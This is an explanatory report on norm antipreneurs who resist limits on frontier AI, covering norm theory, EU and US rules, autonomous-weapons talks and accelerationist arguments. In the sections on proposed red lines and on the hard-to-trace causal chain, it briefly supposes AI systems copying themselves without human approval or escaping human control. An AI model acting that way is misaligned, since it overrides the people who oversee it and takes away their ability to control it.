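# Norm antipreneurs: who resists limits on advanced AI, and how

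## Norms and the present limits on advanced AI

A norm antipreneur is an actor who defends the status quo against people promoting a new norm. The status quo in advanced AI is largely permissive, because a company may build a more capable system unless a specific rule forbids it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some governments have proposed limits on that freedom. Other scientists, large parts of the industry and several governments have opposed some or all of those limits. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

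### What a norm is

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm therefore applies to a particular group, such as doctors, soldiers, states or, in this report, AI developers. It also carries a sense of "ought". Breaking a norm brings disapproval, and keeping it brings praise or, if the norm is well established, no reaction at all.

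Norms overlap with laws, but either can exist without the other. Many drivers exceed the speed limit without shame, and a scientist who presents a colleague's idea as their own may break no law but still lose their standing. Norms also differ from interests and habits. A company that tests its models only because a scandal would drive away customers is following its interest, and it will stop testing once a scandal looks unlikely. A company that always launches its products on a Tuesday is following a habit, and nobody will think worse of it for choosing a Friday.

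In practice the motives mix. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms and self-interested calculation are compatible, since people often calculate how to change what others regard as proper. So a company with a financial stake in a dispute about AI rules may also be contesting a norm.

Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so they look for evidence of it in how people justify themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against the mines, American officials would have had nothing to explain. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that breaks a safety promise and then publishes a long defence gives some evidence that the norm influences it.

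Calling something a norm does not mean approving of it. Norms also supported slavery, and the people who promote a norm always think it is a good one.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines illustrates the first two.

Emergence depends on norm entrepreneurs, the actors who promote a new norm. Here they were a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began a joint campaign in 1992. Armies regarded the mines as an ordinary defensive weapon. The campaigners used graphic images of injured people to make the mines look shameful, and worked to win over governments one at a time. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban.

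In the next stage, the cascade, governments join largely because other governments have joined. They want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves, and they may join even without pressure from a movement at home. France and Britain, which both produced mines, came to support a ban in mid-1997. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African states. That December, more than 120 states signed a treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China had opposed it, and the political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm gain support.

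A norm is internalised when people take it so much for granted that they stop debating it. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. The landmine ban has not reached that stage. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

The model has gaps, which its authors admit. They observe that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted a norm, but they have no theory of why it starts, and many norms never reach that point. They also think it matters which states adopt a norm, as well as how many. A "critical" state is one without which the norm would fail in its purpose, so a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to the ban. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable AI models, so by that test both countries are critical to any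 limit on frontier AI, and dozens of signatures from other countries would change rather little.

A norm's subject also seems to affect how easily it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when the causal chain leading to the injury is short. Landmine injuries fit that description, and an autonomous weapon killing the wrong person fits it fairly well. The chain is much longer for harm that might result from a future AI system escaping human control, and experts dispute several of its links. This argument implies that it is harder to win support for a ban on superintelligence than for a ban on a weapon, whatever the merits of either.

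### The limits that people have proposed

Five kinds of limit recur. The details of the American bills come from *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) published on 4 December.

- Testing before release: someone other than the developer would check a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy want government evaluators inside the companies (the SAFE AI Act), while Representative Lori Trahan would rely on independent organisations (the FRONTIER Act).
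- Red lines: governments would prohibit particular uses or behaviours outright, such as giving AI control over nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human approval. More than 200 prominent figures, Nobel laureates among them, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on such lines by the end of 2026.
- Licensing: a developer would need official approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff proposes this in the MONITOR Act.
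- A pause or ban: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the largest models. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to write a ban into American law.
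- A ban on some autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want a treaty. The main talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single objection can stop a text.

These overlap. All three of the bills above would let the government block a dangerous model, so even a testing bill includes a limited power to ban. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let a federal testing body limit how fast a company's models grow in capability. Hashim and colleagues judge that this would in effect let officials forbid fully automated AI research. They also consider it a weakness that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

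### International rules

No treaty in force limits what an AI model may be able to do, and none requires developers to test a model before release. The closest is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024. It commits the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not cover national defence. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other weapon.

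Most of what governments have agreed about frontier AI comes from a series of summits, whose declarations are political promises without legal force:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park (AI Safety Summit): 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.
- May 2024, Seoul (AI Seoul Summit): 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.
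- February 2025, Paris (AI Action Summit): the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.
- February 2026, New Delhi (AI Impact Summit): the Indian hosts put economic development and wide access at the centre.
- 2027, Geneva: Switzerland is due to host the next one.

### European rules

The European Union does have a binding law, the AI Act, which dates from July 2024 and takes effect in steps. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026), sets out these steps. Bans on certain practices, such as the social scoring of citizens, have applied since February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and their enforcement began a year later.

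Those general-purpose rules matter most for frontier developers. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this stricter class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A company must notify the European Commission that it has such a model but doesn't need permission to release it. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model afterwards. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

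The EU has also postponed part of the law. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. One reason for the delay was that companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for writing them. They published the first standard in October 2026. Even Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), and says the EU has only gained time. The delay covers particular uses of AI, so the duties on frontier models did not change.

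### American federal rules

The United States is home to most of the leading developers, but no federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model before release, get permission to release it, or stop building it. Export controls restrict who may buy the most advanced chips, but they limit foreign customers more than American laboratories.

In Congress, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Sanders's superintelligence ban and two other bills had no date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump's opposition to regulation as part of the difficulty. The three bills that Hashim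 and colleagues compared in December are stronger than their predecessors, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

The federal government has a voluntary scheme, which Trump set up on 2 June 2026 through *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials run a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which of them count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

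The order is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift from AI safety, the concern of an earlier order that the government has rescinded, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. Outsiders also can't easily judge how the scheme works. Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they had not made it public.

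There is some disagreement about how voluntary these limits are. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already wait for official approval. The text of the June order suggests that they don't have to. If officials do hold back releases, they do so without a licensing statute that authorises it.

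On 29 September the White House added a second order and an accord with the industry, and the vice-president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) accepted a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord remains nonbinding, according to Semafor (cited in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety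 Control Deadlines*). A company that misses the deadline will have broken a promise, but whether it faces any consequences depends on the strength of the norm.

### American state rules

Binding American rules aimed at frontier developers come from the states. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires a licence or an official test, so a developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports serious incidents can still train any model it chooses.

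Even these laws may not last. The federal Department of Justice has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress could also override state laws with federal law, which is known as pre-emption. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model and would also override state AI laws. The three bills under consideration in December, however, would leave stronger state laws in place.

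## What makes an actor a norm antipreneur

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle describes how a norm succeeds. They accepted that a new norm has to compete with older ones but wrote little about the people who oppose it, and many later researchers did the same. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield 2015) argues that this neglect distorted the whole field. Political scientists mostly picked cases in which a norm had changed, because change is easier to notice, so the resistance they studied was mainly resistance that had failed. They also favoured norms that Western liberals approve of, such as human rights and arms control.

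A researcher who studies only successful bans cannot tell what made them succeed. The researcher may conclude that campaigns win arguments by showing photographs of victims, even though failed campaigns showed them too.

Bloomfield therefore gave the opposing role its own name, and his definition adds the condition that the status quo an antipreneur defends is "entrenched". A norm can become entrenched through treaties, court precedents and an organisation's voting rules, or through long practice. For example, armies plundered conquered countries for centuries, and other states largely accepted the practice until 1815, although no elaborate body of law supported it.

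Not everyone thinks the role needs its own name. Clifford Bob studied international fights over gun control and gay rights and found that both sides build coalitions, look for friendly forums and smear each other, so he called both "rival entrepreneurs". Bloomfield replies that Bob chose issues with few international rules, so neither side had much of a status quo to defend.

### The advantages of defending

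Someone who promotes a norm has to show that a problem exists and then that the new norm would solve it. An opponent needs to defeat only one of those claims. If a campaign had an even chance of establishing each claim, it would succeed one time in four.

The defenders also have a psychological advantage. Bloomfield draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people tend to keep an idea until it fails badly. Even then, the old idea often survives unless a credible replacement already has support. A new norm has no track record, so opponents can call its supporters naive or dangerous.

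Institutional rules can also favour those defending the status quo. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch quotas only with three-quarters of the votes. Opponents of whaling recruited sympathetic states, the membership grew from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and the commission cut the commercial quota to zero. From then on the same voting rule protected the ban. When Bloomfield wrote, the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, and he estimated that the whaling side would need about 45 more to win back a three-quarters majority. Forty-five recruits would give it only two-thirds of the votes. It would need about 89, even if the other side recruited nobody, so the advantage of defending is larger than he estimated.

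Defenders can also delay a new norm. In 2007 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked for money and a new adviser to promote the "responsibility to protect", the norm that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Opponents fought him in the General Assembly's budget committee, and he did not succeed until 2010. States can also refuse to accept a court's jurisdiction, which stops the court from setting precedents that would strengthen a new norm.

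Bloomfield does not think these advantages always decide the outcome. The great powers that opposed the landmine treaty could not stop it, and he notes that they later changed their behaviour, mainly by not selling mines. A crisis can help either side. In 2011, supporters of the responsibility to protect celebrated NATO's intervention in Libya as a precedent, but the chaos that followed gave their opponents a powerful argument against the next intervention.

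### The range of roles

Few actors are pure promoters or pure resisters, so Bloomfield places four main roles on a spectrum:

- Norm entrepreneur: wants to replace the status quo, and largely agrees with other entrepreneurs on what should replace it.
- Competitor entrepreneur: agrees that a new norm is necessary but disputes its scope or content. Brazil took this role after the Libyan war, when it proposed refinements to the responsibility to protect.
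- Creative resister: accepts some minimal change, under pressure or from partial conviction, while still essentially defending the status quo.
- Norm antipreneur: rejects the need for change and resists it implacably.

He places Bob's rival entrepreneurs in the middle, but only tentatively.

The idea of the creative resister comes from Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn's research on finance after the 2008 crash. Some global banks lobbied outright against new regulation, while accounting firms and credit rating agencies resisted more subtly by promoting financial products with religious or environmental credentials. The eventual reforms adjusted the industry's self-regulation without replacing it. Bloomfield admits that the research leaves open whether these firms were retreating tactically or sincerely thought a little change was needed. The same question arises when a company signs a voluntary safety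 accord while lobbying against a safety law.

Among scientists who disagree about limits on AI, whether someone wants to keep or change the status quo is a better guide to their role than where they come from. Bloomfield expects entrepreneurs and antipreneurs to come from different "normative communities", groups with shared values and a shared reading of history, such as the West or the states of South East Asia. This part of the scheme fits AI badly because many of these scientists trained in the same field and have worked in the same laboratories.

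Bloomfield calls "norm antipreneur" a "neutral-descriptive category" and says that resistance can sometimes be enlightened. His definition would cover a lawyer who defended the ban on torture when the George W. Bush administration tried to loosen it.

### Three ways to resist

Bloomfield's spectrum identifies who resists. In *Contesting the heavens*, Bower and Lantis (2023) object that it does not explain how these actors resist. They describe three strategies, which actors usually combine.

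Rhetorical antipreneurship often begins by denying that there is a problem to regulate. If denial fails, the antipreneur raises substantive objections to the proposed norm's technical details or consequences, or attacks its supporters' motives. Another tactic is decoupling. Campaigners often tie a new norm to one that people already accept, as when they compare autonomous weapons with landmines, and an opponent can insist that the two have nothing in common. The antipreneur may also be deliberately ambiguous and decline to say what it would accept, which leaves the other side without a stated position to work from. The antipreneur uses these tactics to deny the entrepreneurs political support, not to persuade them, but the arguments must still be plausible and polite enough for diplomacy.

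Procedural antipreneurship means using an institution's rules to resist a new norm. Where decisions require consensus, one participant can block a text by withholding consent, and a weak state can do so as easily as a strong one. Antipreneurs also favour bodies with restricted membership, slow proceedings by raising formal objections, and resist moving an issue to a forum that decides by majority vote.

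Behavioural antipreneurship runs from confrontation to apparent compromise. In open non-conformance, the most confrontational form, an actor does what the new norm would forbid before the norm can take hold. A state that develops a weapon during talks on banning it signals its opposition and makes a ban harder, because the weapon now exists. In a defensive concession, at the other end of the range, an actor offers a modest or voluntary measure to head off a stronger one. Both kinds of act have to be public. Bower and Lantis exclude secret violations because the strategy works by showing others that no agreement on the norm exists.

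### American resistance to a space-weapons treaty

Bower and Lantis developed their account by studying two decades of American diplomacy on space weapons. They identified every meeting since 2000 at which delegates discussed the subject in three settings: the UN Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus; the UN committee on the peaceful uses of space; and the General Assembly with two of its committees, which vote by majority. They read and coded the substance of every American statement from those meetings and a selection of Chinese and Russian ones. In all, they drew on hundreds of documents.

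The status quo was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space and all weapons on the moon and other celestial bodies, but does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. In 2002 China and Russia proposed banning those too. They feared the United States would one day put missile interceptors in orbit and weaken their nuclear deterrents. American officials thought the proposal was meant to constrain missile defence. Both sides used the language of norms to pursue their own security.

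The Bush administration first denied that there was a problem, with American officials declaring that "there is simply no problem in outer space for arms control to solve". They also persuaded the Conference on Disarmament to give priority to a treaty on material for nuclear weapons and to discuss space weapons without a mandate to negotiate.

Denial became harder in January 2007, when China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris. The following year China and Russia presented a full draft treaty, and American diplomats moved on to substantive objections. They said the draft did not adequately define a space weapon, did not deal properly with missiles fired from the ground, like the one China had tested, and let states develop and store on Earth the weapons that they could not place in orbit.

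These were serious objections, and China and Russia acknowledged many of them. But the United States also criticised the draft for lacking binding verification and then rejected an offer to negotiate verification later. It proposed no wording of its own and didn't change its position after a revised draft in 2014. China and Russia complained of obstruction, yet they never took the treaty to a body with majority voting, because they wanted to keep their own vetoes.

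Meanwhile the United States came to support voluntary measures for transparency and confidence-building. It voted against a General Assembly resolution on such measures from 2005 to 2008, abstained in 2009 and 2010, and voted in favour from 2011 to 2017. Under Trump it went back to voting against the resolution from 2018 to 2020, objecting that the text linked voluntary measures to negotiations on a treaty. Yet his officials described the measures as an "urgent need". This is good evidence that Washington saw the voluntary measures as an alternative to a treaty rather than a first step towards one.

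The classification is less secure for the United States' announcement in April 2022 that it would unilaterally stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Bower and Lantis state that an American proposal to alter the status quo would count against their account, and the moratorium looks rather like one. They treat it as a modest step because the country had not conducted such a test since 2008, and they infer that it was meant to steer diplomacy away from the treaty. They may be right, but diplomatic statements are weak evidence of motive, and if every concession counts as resistance, nothing an actor does could show that it has changed sides.

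In February 2008 the United States shot down one of its own defunct spy satellites, and many analysts saw this as a show of force. To their credit, Bower and Lantis do not count it as behavioural antipreneurship, because American officials never publicly connected it with their objections to arms control.

They also chose the United States partly because its power made it likely to succeed. Their study is therefore good evidence of how the tactics work but poor evidence of how often they succeed. This is a mild form of the bias Bloomfield complained about, except that it favors cases of successful resistance rather than successful change.

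### Contestation, erosion and power politics

A norm antipreneur wants to keep a new norm from developing at all, while people who contest a norm want to clarify, modify or replace it. They may accept the norm's purpose and argue only about when it applies. The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that such disputes usually strengthen a norm, because people learn what it involves. Bloomfield adds that a dispute about application can also keep a young norm from developing, if it stops precedents from accumulating.

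A critic and a norm antipreneur may raise the same objection. Someone who says that an AI bill defines "frontier model" badly may want a better bill or no bill, and it tends to become clear which when the sponsors offer to fix the definition. In the space talks, the Americans kept their position after the other side had acknowledged many of their complaints, so "antipreneur" fits them better than "critic".

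Norm erosion weakens a standard that people already accept, whereas antipreneurs can succeed by preventing a standard from forming. Early usage was looser. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist writing on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, counted the Bush administration's reinterpretation of the torture ban as antipreneurship, although the ban was already well established.

Erosion is also hard to diagnose without taking sides. Pratt (2019), in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, points out that the officials who defended "enhanced interrogation" claimed that their methods were not torture, rather than that torture was acceptable. A scholar who calls this erosion of the norm against torture has already rejected their defence. Pratt regards the methods as torture, but warns that this has to be argued before the case is called erosion. Similarly, if a laboratory rewrites a safety commitment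 and calls the new version an improvement, an analyst has to show that it is weaker before calling the change erosion.

In the space case, the consensus rule let the United States block negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament without giving a reason. Instead its diplomats submitted detailed analyses, changed their arguments when events made them outdated, and took part in the talks for two decades. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, would say simply that strong states avoid institutions that constrain them, but Bower and Lantis argue that this doesn't explain the diplomats' effort. As with American landmines in South Korea, officials evidently felt they owed an explanation.

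A realist could answer that explanations take little effort to give and that the strongest space power got what it wanted. That answer is partly convincing. The evidence shows that diplomatic norms shaped how the United States resisted, but it is much less clear that they affected the outcome.

### Is permission a norm?

An antipreneur defends a normative status quo, which for frontier AI is largely an absence of rules. It is not obvious that anyone can defend such an absence in Bloomfield's sense.

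Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, argue that armed forces create norms for these weapons through what they build and use, without public debate. Air-defence systems have automated parts of targeting for decades. The people supervising them often have limited time to veto an attack and may not understand how the system selected its target. Bode and colleagues conclude that reduced human control is becoming normal, although governments have not openly endorsed it. If so, a state that blocks a treaty on autonomous weapons is also protecting the standard that military practice is setting in the treaty's place.

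Developers have released powerful AI models without permission for only a few years, whereas plunder went on for centuries. But the expectation behind the practice is older, because software companies have rarely needed a government's approval to publish a program. The clause on licensing in Trump's June order is slight evidence that people see this freedom as proper, not merely as unregulated. The clause may have been routine legal caution, but it may also have reassured developers that officials would respect an accepted freedom.

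The permissive status quo is therefore probably a norm, though a weakly entrenched one outside military affairs. Bloomfield says the distinction between entrepreneurs and antipreneurs is most useful where the status quo is firmly entrenched. The UN weapons talks are a clear case because they operate by consensus. In an American legislature, where both sides lobby the same members, Bob's concept of rival entrepreneurs may describe the contest about as well as Bloomfield's distinction does. Even there, opponents of a bill benefit from the many points at which it can fail.

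### Repeal and mixed positions

An actor is an antipreneur when it defends the status quo and an entrepreneur when it tries to change it. Japan supported whaling throughout, but it was an antipreneur before the 1982 ban and an entrepreneur afterwards. Similarly, a company that opposes an AI safety bill is an antipreneur, but if the bill becomes established law and the company campaigns for repeal, it becomes an entrepreneur, even if its opinion of the law has not changed.

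It can be hard to tell whether an actor is defending the status quo or challenging it, because a law can be passed before it takes effect. Businesses that wanted the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk AI were asking to change a statute, but they were also defending existing practice against duties that had not yet begun. Supporters of federal pre-emption are similarly hard to classify, because they would overturn state laws to preserve or restore a lack of binding rules. Roles can also change when policy is reversed. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes "a total reversal in the US federal stance" on AI regulation. After such a reversal, people who want the old policy back are challengers again. An actor's role therefore depends on the date and the level of government, and any description of it needs to specify both.

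An actor may also support one limit and oppose another. China acted as an entrepreneur when it promoted the ban on space weapons, but its position on autonomous weapons is harder to classify. Bode and colleagues report that China has given "qualified" support to a legal ban but defines the banned weapons narrowly, while Russia has opposed any binding instrument. Russia easily fits the antipreneur role. China could be a competitor entrepreneur that prefers a smaller ban, or a creative resister whose ban would not affect its own programmes. One test is whether the Chinese definition would prohibit any weapon that someone is building or plans to build. If it would not, the offer works as a defensive concession, whatever China intended.

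Motive causes a similar difficulty when people argue that existing law is enough. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, report the view that new norms for military AI are unnecessary, because humanitarian and human rights law already applies and seeking new norms would divert attention from it. American diplomats made much the same argument about space. But a lawyer who wants existing law strictly enforced may also make this argument in good faith. The lawyer still resists a new norm, so "antipreneur" can describe their role in that dispute without implying that they want fewer restraints on war.

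### The concept applied to AI

One of the earliest public uses of the term concerned AI weapons. Bloomfield began developing the concept in 2013, and he and Shirley Scott held a workshop on it in Toronto in March 2014. Carpenter saw the workshop's title, could find no published definition, and borrowed the word for a post on Duck of Minerva. *New Scientist* had reported that Russia would deploy armed robots to guard missile bases without a human in control, shortly before governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Carpenter suggested that a state might use such a deployment to establish a practice before anyone could write rules against it. Her suggestion anticipated what Bower and Lantis later called open non-conformance.

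A reader pointed out that the report quoted no Russian official and that the video it linked to described the robot as remote-controlled. Carpenter corrected the post and said that Russia might not be a good example. She also asked whether a provocative deployment weakens the campaign for a norm or strengthens it by making the danger vivid, though her case could no longer help answer that question.

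*Antipreneurial behavior in conflict over norms*, a thesis, applies the concept most directly. It analyses documents from the UN weapons talks to see how states resist a preventive ban. It finds that they block formal negotiations, treat legal reviews of new weapons, in which a state checks that a weapon complies with existing law, as sufficient regulation, and present AI as a help to the laws of war. These tactics correspond to procedural obstruction, denial that a new rule is needed, and counter-framing. The thesis puts some governments in a separate "ambivalent" group because their conduct fits neither side. It concludes that resistance put supporters of a ban on the defensive. Documents can show that supporters changed their arguments, but they are weaker evidence that resistance was the cause.

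The split between states has since become clear. In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support of a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. The 163 supporters are more than four-fifths of the UN's members, far above the third that a norm cascade usually needs, but the states that refused to sign the declaration include three of the largest developers of autonomous weapons.

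Beyond weapons, little published work applies the concept to AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2023)*, a research agenda, listed norm entrepreneurship in AI governance as a promising research subject, which suggests that even the promoters of AI norms had received little attention by then. Bower and Lantis named autonomous weapons as a suitable comparison with space but did not make the comparison. Searching for "resistance" can mislead, because the word often refers to opposition to AI itself. HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025), from a Berlin research institute, is about artists, workers and activists who oppose AI systems, including the writers whose strike stopped Hollywood for 148 days. Many of them want limits on AI, which makes them closer to norm entrepreneurs.

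Extending the theory to frontier AI therefore takes some care. Bower and Lantis wrote about competition between governments, which have votes, vetoes and seats at negotiations. Companies have some comparable means of resistance, and the banks and accounting firms in Campbell-Verduyn's research are a useful precedent. A scientist who publicly doubts that AI could cause human extinction usually has no vote to withhold or model to release. Such a person resists mainly by argument, so their resistance looks the same as sincere scientific disagreement.

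## Accelerationism and the case that delay is the greater harm

Accelerationists also resist limits mainly by argument. They think AI will do so much good that slowing it down is more dangerous than going ahead. The best-known version is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos announced in May 2022. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, several users asked in response what it was.

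The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, Jezos recalls that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". According to the Wikipedia article *Effective accelerationism*, Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

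### Two founding texts

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonyms, set out the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy, and that living things do this well because they copy themselves. Intelligence helps them find more energy. In this view, companies and states are larger organisms competing for resources, so capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. The aim of e/acc is to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

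Jezos and bayeslord argue from this picture that regulators, with simple models of a chaotic system and incomplete information about it, will often get things wrong. They also argue that regulators tend to reduce variety. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, under which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They apply it to companies by analogy with organisms, which doesn't prove that it holds for companies.

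A reader's comment under the *Notes* objects by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the physics is right, a tendency in nature isn't a reason to want its outcome. Jezos and bayeslord argue that adaptive societies will eventually outperform static ones, but that prediction doesn't show that the outcome would be good.

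The second text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), has had a much larger audience. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published it in October 2023. He relies on economics more than physics. He argues that growth can come only from population, natural resources or technology, and that the first two have limits. He also argues that markets find uses for technology better than planners do, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers. He names the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should restrain a new technology until it knows the technology is safe, as an "enemy" and blames it for holding back nuclear power.

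Andreessen openly acknowledged e/acc's influence. He put the accounts of Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints", and 404 Media noted that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. But while Andreessen insists that the machines work for us, the *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, so a future of machines without people might count as success.

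### Permissionless innovation and d/acc

Permissionless innovation is an older and more modest doctrine, which the policy scholar Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book. It holds that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one must first make a strong case that it would do serious harm. Because this is a rule about the burden of proof, enough evidence can justify a restriction. The doctrine also gives no reason to object when a company decides to shelve a product, whereas an accelerationist would regret the decision because they think faster progress is good in itself, or close to it.

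Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares some of e/acc's enthusiasm but wants to accelerate selectively. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as air filtering, open-source vaccines and secure software. He agrees that delay does enormous harm, and he thinks a general slowdown would be unstable because whoever cheated would get ahead. But he objects that undirected acceleration does not adequately address the risk that AI disempowers humanity.

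The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who told him that superintelligence might arrive before anyone had built the defences. He replied that he would start with legal liability. If convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips could stop running unless three international bodies signed off every week. This makes him a competitor entrepreneur in Bloomfield's terms, with a position far from e/acc's.

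### The argument in premises

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". He doesn't set out the steps, but the argument needs something like these:

1. AI will prevent a great deal of death and suffering.
2. Limits on AI delay those benefits.
3. The delay costs more than the risk it removes.
4. Therefore, limits on AI are wrong.

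The first premise is the most secure. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) observed that supporters and opponents of restricting AI both tend to believe it is vastly powerful. Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, but he doesn't estimate how many lives it would save or when. A drug designed by AI still has to pass clinical trials and reach patients, so a better model may save few people in its first years. He would probably reply that technology brought vaccines and the Green Revolution. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. That finding is about who gets the gains, so it can't show that the gains from a particular technology exceed its harms.

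Whether a limit delays the benefits of AI depends on the limit. A ban on training larger models would not stop a hospital from using the models it has, and a rule against AI copying itself is unlikely to delay a cancer drug. Buterin argues that his emergency brake would do developers little harm until somebody used it. Accelerationists answer that restrictions grow and that nobody can list the experiments they prevent. Andreessen's example of nuclear power is fair, but it makes caution look especially bad. In the early 1960s, the American drug regulator Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

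The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because a cure can still arrive a year late but extinction can't be reversed. Markets can correct failures only if people survive them. Andreessen gives no probability of extinction. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" and asserts that people will always be the masters of technology. Jezos and bayeslord argue that conscious intelligence will outcompete the unconscious kind, so the future won't belong to "zombie" machines, but that wouldn't ensure that humans survive.

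A better reply for accelerationists is that a limit may cause deaths without removing much risk. Buterin, who does not oppose all limits, thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules. Rivals abroad might also continue developing AI, an argument that needs separate treatment.

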